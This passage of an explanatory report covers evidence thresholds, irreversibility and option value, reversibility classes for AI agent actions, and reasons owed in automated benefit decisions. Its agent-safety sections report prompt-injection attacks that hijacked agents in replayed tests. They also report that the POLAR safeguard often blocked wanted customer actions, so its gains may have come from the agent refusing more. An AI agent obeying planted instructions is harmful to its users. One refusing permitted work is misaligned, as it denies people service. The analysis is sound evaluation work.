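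Günther deliberately leaves out the public's safety, and his result depends on this. A court may have good reason to leave it out, since the state shouldn't punish someone merely because doing so is useful. That reason doesn't apply to an engineer deciding when an automatic brake should engage.

### When a small probability is enough

The formula can also give thresholds far below one half. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that the standard should depend on the consequence of the decision rather than the nature of the accusation. In one case they describe, a jury acquitted a Vermont police officer of sexually harassing a colleague. Four other women were ready to give similar evidence, but the court did not let them testify. The police department reinstated the officer straight after the acquittal, as though it needed as much evidence to dismiss him as a court needed to imprison him.

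In one of their examples, an applicant for a teaching job has a 6 per cent chance of being a sexual harasser. If there are other good applicants, and the school can reject this one privately and without giving reasons, a wrong rejection does little harm, while a wrong appointment could do a great deal. If a wrong appointment is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold for rejection is 1/20, or 5 per cent, so a 6 per cent chance is enough to reject this applicant.

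They would demand more before a school fired a teacher over the same suspicion. Employees build their lives around their jobs, other people notice when they are fired, and the stigma can follow them to the next employer. A school that keeps a teacher can still dismiss them later, but can seldom undo a dismissal.

The argument for rejecting the applicant assumes that they can find work elsewhere. They may not be able to if many schools use the same screening software, because each school would reject them on the same 6 per cent suspicion. The harm to the applicant would then be much closer to the harm of being fired, and the threshold for rejection should rise accordingly. The argument also assumes that the school doesn't have to give reasons, but the law sometimes requires them.

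*On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (Page, 1983) derives a low threshold of proof for a public decision. Suppose a drug for nausea in pregnancy brings relief worth $300 million but may cause birth defects that would cost $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion multiplied by the probability that the drug causes birth defects, so it exceeds the benefit once that probability is above 30 per cent. A court that banned drugs only when harm was more likely than not would leave some on the market that do more expected harm than good.

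### Who decides what an error costs

To use Kaplan's formula, someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is, and people disagree enormously about this. Jellema reports a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that one unnecessary restraint was as bad as failing to restrain 141 people who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought that one failure to restrain was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. The formula gives a threshold of 99 per cent for the patients' answer and 12.5 per cent for the psychiatrists' answer.

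Legal scholars haven't agreed on this for criminal trials either. In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, Laudan and Saunders describe significant disagreement about how desirable the four outcomes are and even about which equation to use.

Jellema suggests comparing the threshold with the assumptions behind it and revising either if they conflict. He imagines a law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent further crimes. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10 per cent. That seems far too low for two years' detention, so he rechecks the assumption and finds that it came from a remark about murder and a three-day stay in hospital. When he treats the two errors as closer in severity, the threshold is near 50 per cent, which he finds reasonable.

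Jellema adjusted the numbers until they gave the answer he wanted, and a sceptic could object to that. But doing so also exposed a bad assumption, and anyone who dislikes the result can now see which number to dispute. If a bank published the costs it used to set its cut-off, its critics could dispute those in the same way.

### How people respond to the threshold

Kaplow's deeper objection to the usual way of setting standards is that it takes everyone's behaviour as given. A court asks how likely it is that this defendant did wrong, but people change what they do when the standard changes. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of a lawsuit. Kaplow would set the standard by comparing these effects. Weak evidence should be enough when the harmful acts are severe and easy to deter and little useful activity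 is at risk. The evidence should be very strong when a low standard would deter little harm and frighten many people away from useful activity.

Raising the standard of proof can, oddly, lead courts to punish more innocent people. A higher standard weakens deterrence, which leads to more crimes, more investigations and so more chances to accuse the wrong person.

Allen and Stein reply that nobody could gather the information that Kaplow's scheme needs, and that the law already accounts for many of these effects in how it defines each wrong. Kaplow concedes that there are many factors and that they are hard to measure. He also says that decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a drug, are much closer to choosing a medical treatment, where one weighs the likelihoods and consequences directly. Deleting a database is a decision of that kind, but an automated accusation of benefit fraud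 is not, because a low threshold for accusing people may deter eligible people from claiming.

### Probabilities or competing stories

Allen and Stein argue that courts use mathematical probability only in a few well-defined kinds of case. Elsewhere, they say, judges and jurors mostly compare the two sides' stories and choose the one that makes better sense of the evidence, an approach known as relative plausibility. One of their arguments is the conjunction paradox. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, and the two claims are independent and each 70 per cent likely. Each claim passes the preponderance test, but the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. On a strict reading the plaintiff should lose, although most people would say the plaintiff has the stronger case.

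In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) tries to keep both the probabilities and the stories. He proposes that a court compare the probability of the plaintiff's story with that of each specific alternative, not with the combined probability of everything else that might have happened. In the contract case, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 49 per cent and the story that there was a contract but no breach has 21 per cent, so the plaintiff wins. Cheng argues that the familiar 50 per cent rule is correct only when the defendant's story is simply that the plaintiff's is false.

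Comparing stories would be a dangerous rule for an agent about to delete data, though it may be a good way to settle a dispute between two people. Suppose a safe deletion requires that the agent has the right database, that no needed data will be lost, and that the owner wants the deletion. If each condition is 99 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three hold is about 97 per cent. The story in which they all hold is by far the best one, but acting on it still carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate here because the data is lost whichever condition fails.

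### Putting a number on doubt

Cheng writes that most American courts don't allow prosecutors to quantify reasonable doubt, and Ross reports that appeal courts tend to reject attempts to explain it further. English judges now prefer to tell jurors to convict if they are "sure". *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable* (2003) quotes Jon Newman, an American appeals judge who was unsettled by a phrase that would "become less clear the more we explain it".

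One reason for the reluctance is that setting a number means openly accepting some errors. *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, notes for a philosophy course on MIT OpenCourseWare, discusses Kaplan's worry that telling jurors to convict when 99.5 per cent sure would sound like permission to get one conviction in 200 wrong. Kaplan also thought no single number could be right, since the consequences of a mistake differ between crimes and even between defendants.

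Jurors' own estimates of how sure they must be to convict are not much help in setting a threshold. *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* reports that people give very different thresholds when asked directly than when researchers calculate them from how people value the four outcomes (correct and mistaken convictions and acquittals). The study attributes this to confusion about which error is worse. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, argue for stating a number in jury instructions, which would at least give every juror the same threshold.

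A jury can leave its standard of proof vague, but a program that refuses loans below a certain score has a numerical threshold whether or not the bank publishes it. Keeping the threshold secret only prevents other people from asking whether it suits the consequences of wrong decisions.

### How much evidence is behind the number

Two estimates of 95 per cent can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose one fraud detector was right in 19 of 20 checked cases, and another in 19,000 of 20,000. A standard statistical calculation puts the first detector's true accuracy between about 75 and 99.9 per cent, and the second's between 94.7 and 95.3 per cent. The second estimate has more weight, meaning that it rests on more relevant evidence.

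In its simplest form, the threshold formula ignores the weight of evidence. If someone must decide without learning anything more and believes the probability is 95 per cent in both cases, the formula treats both detectors alike. Defenders of the formula can reply that a careful person wouldn't hold the same belief in both cases. Someone who starts with no idea of a detector's accuracy, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, should estimate (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91 per cent, for the first detector and still 95 per cent for the second. Thin evidence therefore lowers the estimate. It also makes further checking more valuable, since another 20 cases could change the first estimate a lot but would hardly change the second.

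This doesn't remove the problem entirely. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine that a school knows only that an applicant is called Ralph Bizzle, that a teacher of that name once molested a child, and that 17 teachers in the country share the name. The probability that the applicant is that man is 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent, the same as in their earlier example. They hesitate to reject him on that basis because he may have done nothing wrong at all, whereas an applicant with a record of touching students too often has probably done something at least faintly wrong. Many people would add that the school knows nothing about him except his name. A machine-learning score can raise a similar problem if it is based on a few facts that an applicant shares with strangers.

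One remedy is to set separate requirements for the probability and for how well established it is. Jellema notes that some legal systems already do this when courts predict whether someone is dangerous. Page describes a version for negligence. If a precaution would have cost $1,000 and the threatened harm was $5,000, the plaintiff must show that the chance of injury was above 20 per cent, and must convince the court that this claim is more likely true than not. An AI developer could require both a high score and a minimum number of similar past cases with checked outcomes. A case that fails the second test would go to a person, however high the score.

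### Whether stakes change what one knows

So far this report has treated the stakes as affecting what a person should do, and the evidence alone as determining what they should believe. Some philosophers deny that the two are so separate. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

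Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, which is useful when the same finding will guide decisions with very different consequences. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He said that settling on a probability means accepting the claim that the probability has that value, so scientists must still judge whether the evidence for that claim is good enough.

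A more radical view, which philosophers call pragmatic encroachment, is that whether someone knows something can depend on the stakes. Jason Stanley defended it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with a story about Hannah, who drives past her bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks before. If little depends on her getting to the bank on Saturday, most readers will agree that she knows it will be open. If she has a large bill to pay and no money in her account, Stanley holds that she doesn't know, although her evidence is the same.

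Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for a similar conclusion from the principle that if you know something, you are in a good enough position to act on it. Suppose a stranger on a platform tells you that the train stops at your station. On an ordinary day that is enough for you to board, but if your career depends on getting there, you ought to check first. If knowing would entitle you to board without checking, then in that case you don't know that the train stops there. The argument assumes both this principle and that you can know something without being absolutely certain of it.

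Critics mostly attack the first assumption. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and looks at the notes again before removing a kidney in the afternoon. It seems natural to say that the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased but should check anyway, because of what would happen if she were wrong. Critics also find it strange that someone could lose knowledge merely because a bill arrived. Experiments haven't settled the question. Ángel Pinillos found in 2012 that when a lot depends on an essay, people think a student must proofread it more times before knowing that it has no errors. But David Rose and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), surveyed people in many countries about a version of the bank story and found that the stakes made little difference to whether they said the person knew.

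Both sides agree that Hannah should check and that the surgeon should read the notes, so the dispute rarely changes what anyone ought to do. The disagreement between Rudner and Jeffrey has more practical effect. When a system that reads X-rays reports "no fracture", it applies a threshold that its developer chose for every patient. It could instead report a 3 per cent chance of a fracture and let the doctor choose the threshold, which is more useful if the doctor knows that the patient is a professional dancer. Even then, the 3 per cent depends on which past X-rays the developer counted as fractures when radiologists disagreed.

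## How irreversibility raises the requirement

The threshold formula compares acting with not acting, as if the decision-maker had to choose now and for good. Often the decision-maker could instead wait, find out more and then decide. An irreversible act removes that option. This loss is in addition to any harm a mistake does, so an irreversible act needs a stronger case than a reversible one with the same immediate payoffs.

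If a government preserves a forest this year, it can still clear it next year, but if it clears the forest, it can't undo the decision. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that the freedom to choose later has a value of its own. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including Fisher, used averages in this way.

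### A worked example

Suppose acting is worth 10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and not acting is worth 0. If the choice is now or never, the formula gives a threshold of 20/(20 + 10), or 67 per cent, for the probability that acting is right.

Now suppose that waiting a day costs 1 and reveals the truth. Someone who waits will act only if acting is right, so waiting is worth 10p − 1. Acting now is at least as good when

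10p − 20(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 1

The 10p cancels because the decision-maker gets that gain either way. This leaves 20(1 − p) ≤ 1, so acting now requires p to be at least 95 per cent. The payoffs of acting are the same as before, so the requirement is higher only because the decision-maker can wait and learn. Below 10 per cent, waiting isn't worthwhile either, because the expected gain of 10p is less than the 1 lost by waiting.

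Suppose instead that the decision-maker can undo a wrong act, at a total cost of 2 including any harm done in the meantime. Acting now then beats waiting when 2(1 − p) ≤ 1, so 50 per cent is enough. In general, if a wrong act costs L in the end and waiting for the answer costs c, acting now requires

p ≥ 1 − c/L

as long as waiting is better than giving up altogether.

Being able to undo an act can be worth more than being able to wait. At 80 per cent confidence, acting irreversibly is worth 4 on average, waiting is worth 7, and acting with an undo is worth 7.6. But an undo only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If people catch nine mistakes in ten and the tenth does the full damage, the average loss from a wrong act is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, and the confidence needed to act rather than wait rises from 50 to 74 per cent.

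Economists call the value of being able to learn before committing the option value, or quasi-option value. As Fisher sets it out, it is the difference between choosing after the truth is known and choosing before:

option value = E[max(value of acting, value of not acting)] − max(E[value of acting], E[value of not acting])

E is the average over everything that may turn out to be true. At 80 per cent confidence, the first term is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the second is 4, so the option value is 4. It can never be negative, because a person can ignore useless information. It also doesn't depend on the person disliking risk.

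Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar measure for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that their measure is the net value of waiting, while Arrow and Fisher's is the value of what one learns by waiting. In the example, the net value is 7 − 4 = 3, because waiting costs 1.

These results are firmest for all-or-nothing choices. Where people can choose how much to do, such as how many old records to delete this month, economists have disagreed about whether expecting to learn more later always means they should do less at first. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that true exceptions are rare in practice.

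### When more evidence is worth gathering

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says a firm should commit to building only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The same rule applies to any test, second opinion or phone call to the owner of some data. More evidence is worth gathering as long as the expected improvement to the decision outweighs the time and money needed to get it.

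Evidence that can't change the decision is therefore worth nothing. With the original payoffs and no undo, a decision-maker who is 80 per cent sure will act, because the threshold is 67 per cent. A test that will move this figure to either 70 or 90 per cent is useless, because the decision-maker will act either way. A test that will move it to either 60 or 100 per cent, with equal chances, is worth up to 1, because half the time it prevents an act with an expected loss of 2.

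Evidence is worth most near the threshold. A conclusive answer is worth 6.67 to someone who is 67 per cent sure, but only 1 to someone who is 95 per cent sure. Two tests may be worth having together even if neither could change the decision alone, so someone who considers only the next test may stop too soon.

Delaying a decision helps only if someone can use the time to resolve the uncertainty. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes this a condition of the whole argument for delay. An agent that pauses for an hour before deleting a database, without asking anyone or checking anything, is no better placed to decide afterwards. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act, as with a new drug that nobody has taken. A small trial can then serve the same purpose as waiting, provided it does no lasting harm.

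There is only limited evidence on how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, respondents appeared to value a year's chance to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

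### When waiting does the damage

So far, waiting has reduced the payoff by a small, fixed amount, but a patient who is getting worse may lose far more. Suppose a doctor is considering a risky drug with the payoffs above, and a test that reduces the payoff by 1 will show tomorrow whether the patient needs it. If a day's delay cuts the drug's benefit from 10 to 4, waiting is worth 4p − 1, and the probability of need required to justify treating now falls from 95 to 73 per cent.

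If the delay is itself irreversible, the requirement can fall further than that. Suppose a patient who needs the drug and doesn't get it today will suffer permanent damage worth −20. The test result would come too late to help, so the doctor has to choose between treating now, worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and not treating, worth −20p. Treating is better when p is above 40 per cent. This threshold is lower than in the simple now-or-never case, even though giving the drug is just as irreversible, because withholding it is now irreversible too.

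This is a problem for strong forms of the precautionary principle, which forbid an act that might do serious or irreversible harm until someone has shown it to be safe. In the formula, they require p to be practically 100 per cent. That follows only if waiting has no downside or the possible loss is unlimited. Such a principle forbids giving the patient the drug and, read consistently, also forbids withholding it.

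A defender of the strong principle could reply that some losses are so large, and some delays do so little harm, that the formula requires something close to proof. If a wrong act would do a million times as much harm as waiting, the threshold is 99.9999 per cent. The strong principle is then a reasonable shortcut, especially if nobody trusts the probabilities. It is no longer reasonable when acting and waiting could each cause a grave and permanent loss.

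Official versions of the principle are mostly weaker. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage (quoted in Sunstein, 2008, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*). This fits the economics well. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For climate change, that can mean cutting emissions before the science is settled, or "act, then learn". The OECD adds that there are two irreversibilities to weigh, because warming can't be reversed and money spent on controlling emissions can't be recovered.

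Sunstein also points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can't get that afternoon back for work. Besides the loss of flexibility, people who call a harm irreversible often mean that it destroys something, such as a species, that is different in kind from anything offered in return. Sunstein doesn't think this tells us how much precaution to take. But it does affect what should count as undoing a decision. For example, paying a family for its deleted photographs doesn't undo the deletion.

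### Classifying what an agent does

An AI agent can't work out the value of waiting unless it, or whoever sets its permissions, knows which of its actions someone could reverse. Canada's impact levels mention reversibility but rate a whole system at a time, and an agent may read a file, book a flight and delete a folder within a minute. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort individual actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule:

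| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, login credentials and availability | Ask every time |
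| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without authorisation |

The most serious effect of an action determines its class, and an action that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4.

An agent can exactly undo an action only if someone recorded the earlier state in full beforehand, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet only the first of these conditions.

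Because of the third condition, disclosure is always R4. An agent can delete a message it posted, but it can't make readers forget it, and restoring a backup doesn't help. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar set of classes but treats a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's medical records. The stricter rule therefore seems the better default for an agent that can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

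Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row, and the experimenters then undid the agent's work by dropping the table. This returned the database to its original state but deleted the other person's row. When the experimenters added a check for later changes, it blocked the undo and saved the row. An action should therefore count as restorable only if undoing it preserves other people's later work as well as the original data.

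### How well the classes hold up

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools that agents can use, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then checked the drafts by reviewing a sample of 150 tools. He rated 148 of them: 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe, and six were less severe. The sample included all 31 tools drafted as R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking, and Sufi kept only one of them in that class.

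The review can't show how accurate the drafts are, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Still, the disagreements show that people who apply the same definitions can differ over what counts as an outside observer or who would carry out a recovery. Such differences do the most harm at R1.

The classes let an agent make restorable changes freely, but this did not reduce interruptions in a test by Waghmare and Sufi. They used recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs, all by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that asks before any change. In the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, which made up most of these runs, both would have asked the same number of times.

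The system did better on attacks, in which text planted by an outsider tries to hijack the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The system would have stopped to ask before all 29, and the simple rule before 18. The whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as a way for private data to leak. These results also come from replays, in which no user approved or refused anything, so they don't show how much harm the system would prevent.

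### Looking for a way back before acting

A fixed label can't show whether recovery is possible in the current situation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse an action before allowing it. The system relies on a manually written catalogue of which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and on a record of the current state.

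POLAR scores each step in the recovery. An exact reversal scores w, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry, which can be at most 1. A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), so a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for the fee scores 0.855. An action with irreversible or external effects scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

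POLAR's output is more useful to a reviewer than a bare verdict because it names the steps that are supposed to reverse the action, which the reviewer can check. But POLAR doesn't test these steps, so the sequence is only a proposal. Its score isn't a probability of recovery, because POLAR takes the lowest step score instead of multiplying the scores of independent steps. The same cut-off of 0.80 applies whether a failed recovery would lose a small fee or a company's records.

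Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a 0-to-1 scale in the airline tasks. But stronger models often did worse with POLAR, as did most models in the shop tasks, where it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted.

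Another test casts doubt on whether the search helped. The researchers removed every kind of recovery from the catalogue except exact reversal, which the airline's tools didn't offer. POLAR then refused nearly every change, yet the tested model's score rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full catalogue. The benefit may therefore have come from refusing more often. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

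### The database, with and without a backup

Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, it is R4. A backup changes the class only if it meets the three conditions. Deleting a database that is out of use is R1 if the agent has a complete, current copy that it can restore by itself. If the newest copy is three months old, the deletion is still R4 because three months of records are gone. If only the hosting company's staff can restore the data, it is R3. Deleting a live database is at least R3 even with a perfect copy, because the service goes down and customers may act on incomplete records before anyone restores the data.

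The PocketOS deletion looked like R4, but Railway later recovered the data, which made it closer to R3. Railway's 48-hour hold also makes the class depend on time, because a deletion that the customer can reverse on Monday may be permanent by Thursday.

An agent must be much surer before it takes an action that can't be undone. Suppose a wrong deletion with no backup costs $500,000, a correct one saves $50 in storage, and asking the owner settles the matter but takes $20 of their time. To delete without asking, the agent needs to be at least 1 − 20/500,000, or 99.996 per cent, confident that the deletion is correct. If a tested backup limits the total cost of a mistake to $100, it needs only 80 per cent confidence. Without a backup, the agent would therefore have to justify not asking as well as the deletion itself, and it could hardly ever do so with only $50 to gain.

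Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't remove the consequences of an irreversible step once an agent has taken it. The remedy is to change the tools so that their effects can be reversed or irreversible steps come last. For the database, that means making a copy and testing it before the agent gets permission to delete anything. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy qualifies an action as restorable only if the system has confirmed the copy beforehand. If the confirmation fails, the action returns to its original class.

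## Reasons owed to the person affected

An agent that asks before deleting a database lets the owner say no, but people usually learn that an institution has refused them a loan or benefit only after the decision is made. What they can still do then depends largely on the reasons they get.

Suppose a welfare agency's software stops a man's payments because he seems to have earned too much. If the letter says only that he no longer qualifies, he can complain but can't point to a specific mistake. Suppose it also says that the software divided his yearly earnings of $26,000 evenly across 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 for each. He would see the error immediately, because he earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing after that. He could then send his payslips and argue that the agency should count what he earned in each fortnight. If the agency is right, he at least learns how much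 he can earn next year without losing the benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme used this kind of averaging to demand money back from welfare recipients until late 2019.

Having to give reasons may also improve the decision. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), officials who write reasons examine their own thinking more carefully, and judges can then see what they are reviewing. Automated decisions don't improve in this way if a template produces the letter after the model has decided, because nobody has thought the case through again, however thorough the letter looks.

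### Before a benefit stops

The main American test of how much protection people should get before losing a benefit comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It told him why and invited him to reply. Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency ended the payments anyway, and he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

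The official summary of the case, in vLex's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, lists three factors for a court to weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because the recipients had barely enough to live on. In *Mathews*, the Court reasoned that disabled workers were likely to be less desperate, since their benefits didn't depend on financial need, and that they would get full back pay if they won later. Disability decisions also relied mostly on medical reports, which a doctor can explain as well in writing as in person.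 Hearings would cost money, as would paying ineligible people while they waited for one, and the Court added that deserving claimants might end up bearing these costs.

Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits were cut, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture was repossessed. Back pay can replace missed benefits but doesn't return a house, so a benefit cut is less reversible than it looks.

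Each factor can weigh differently in an automated benefit cut. The private interest depends on how long the recipient must wait for a correction and what else they have to live on. The agency may already know some of this, for example because the household also receives food aid.

The risk of error depends on the evidence the software uses. A doctor's recent report about one patient is much better evidence than earnings averaged over a year. Published error rates also need careful interpretation. In *Mathews* the parties cited reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent for the same programme. The low figure was the overall rate, while the high one covered only people who had appealed after the agency reconsidered their case and turned them down again. An agency that counts only successful appeals as errors will report few errors if its letters are too vague for anyone to appeal.

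The government's costs also change. Once an agency has built a system that records its reasons, printing them in each letter costs very little, but every hearing still takes an official's time.

The three factors can be put roughly into a formula, although the Court didn't use one and said that financial cost alone could not settle the matter. If a wrong cut does harm L, and a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrong cut from e₀ to e₁, the safeguard is worth its cost c per case when

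(e₀ − e₁) × L > c

Suppose software wrongly cuts benefits for 8 in every 100 recipients, and a caseworker's review before each cut would lower that to 3. The review costs $260 per case, including payments to ineligible people during the delay. For recipients who would face eviction, a harm of $6,000, the review is worth 0.05 × 6,000 = $300, so the agency should do it. The review is worth only $50 for recipients with savings, who would lose $1,000 in worry and inconvenience before their back pay arrives, so the agency should skip it for them. But if a letter with specific reasons costs $2 and helps 1 recipient in 100 avoid a wrong cut, it is worth $10 even to recipients with savings.

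A specific explanation can therefore be worth giving even when a hearing isn't. Eldridge received reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer before his payments stopped. The Court approved that whole procedure, so *Mathews* offers little support for an agency that cuts benefits by software and sends a one-line notice. The *Mathews* calculation also understates the value of reasons when software is involved, because one recipient who spots a faulty rule may expose the same error in thousands of other cases.

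### Reasons that reflect the stakes

*Mathews* mostly concerns what happens before a decision. Canadian courts have said more about how the content of the reasons should change with the stakes.

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to parents who, unknown to him, were Russian spies living under false names. In 2014 an official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the exception covers only people whose parents had diplomatic privileges. It also restated how courts should review officials' decisions.

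Not every official decision needs written reasons. Courts tend to require them when the person had a right to take part in the process, when a refusal would affect them significantly, or when they can appeal. When a decision could seriously harm someone, the reasons they receive "must reflect the stakes". If the consequences are particularly harsh, the official must also explain why the decision "best reflects the legislature's intention". The Court's examples of such consequences are threats to a person's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood. The French text of the judgment is a little more pointed. It requires the official to explain why the decision best reflects that intention *malgré* (despite) the harsh consequences.

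Daly (2021), in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Contemporary Administrative Law*, interprets the duty to give reasons as requiring officials to show that they listened to the person affected, not just that they let the person speak. A few paragraphs can be enough if they address the right points, which even a long decision can fail to do.

That is roughly what happened in *Mason*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2023. The Court had to decide whether Canada could deport two men on security grounds for alleged acts of violence unconnected to national security. One of them, Mr Mason, had no criminal convictions. The immigration tribunal gave reasons in his case that looked careful. It set out the accepted method for interpreting a statute, compared neighbouring provisions, consulted a dictionary and discussed earlier cases.

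But the tribunal's reasons left out some of Mason's main arguments. He had argued that the tribunal's reading would leave him worse off than if a court had convicted him, because a convicted person could ask to stay on humanitarian grounds and he could not. He had also argued that it would make bar fights and schoolyard fights a matter of national security. An appeal court had been confident that the tribunal considered these points implicitly. The Supreme Court disagreed, since the tribunal had answered his other arguments and said nothing about these. It also faulted the tribunal for ignoring relevant international law. It quoted *Vavilov* that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable", because the official also has to justify it to the person concerned.

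The omission was plainer in *Pepa v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2025. Dorinela Pepa came to Canada from Albania in 2018 on a permanent resident visa issued to her as her father's unmarried dependent child. She told the border officer that she had recently married, and the officer let her in while officials looked into it. Nine days after her visa expired, the immigration board held a hearing and ordered her to leave. The law lets a foreigner who "holds" a permanent resident visa appeal such an order. The appeal tribunal decided that she no longer held one and therefore had no right to appeal.

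Seven of the nine judges found the tribunal's decision unreasonable. The tribunal had relied on cases about an older version of the law and a case about a cancelled visa, without explaining why they applied to an expired visa. It had also hardly considered that Pepa would be separated from her family and barred from Canada for five years. *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies*, from Administrative Law Matters, quotes the majority as saying that the stakes were "not as high as in the penal context", though the majority still considered the consequences severe. So the judges treated the stakes as a matter of degree and didn't require her case to fit a fixed category of high-stakes decisions.

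Toh, in *Pepa*, a guide for immigration lawyers, takes the word "best" literally. An official who chooses a reading of a law that has harsh results must explain why it fits the legislature's intention better than the other possible readings. *Don't just do it—justify it!* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Torys, describes this as a higher burden of justification.

Two judges dissented in the case because they thought it was enough that the tribunal had followed its own settled practice. Justice Rowe agreed with the majority that the decision was unreasonable, but he would have sent the question back to the tribunal, which knew the statute better. The majority instead declared that only one reading of the statute was reasonable. Administrative Law Matters agrees with Rowe. A court that begins by asking for better reasons can easily end up making the decision itself. Toh wonders whether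 officials with limited resources will write better reasons, or whether the courts will have to step in more often.

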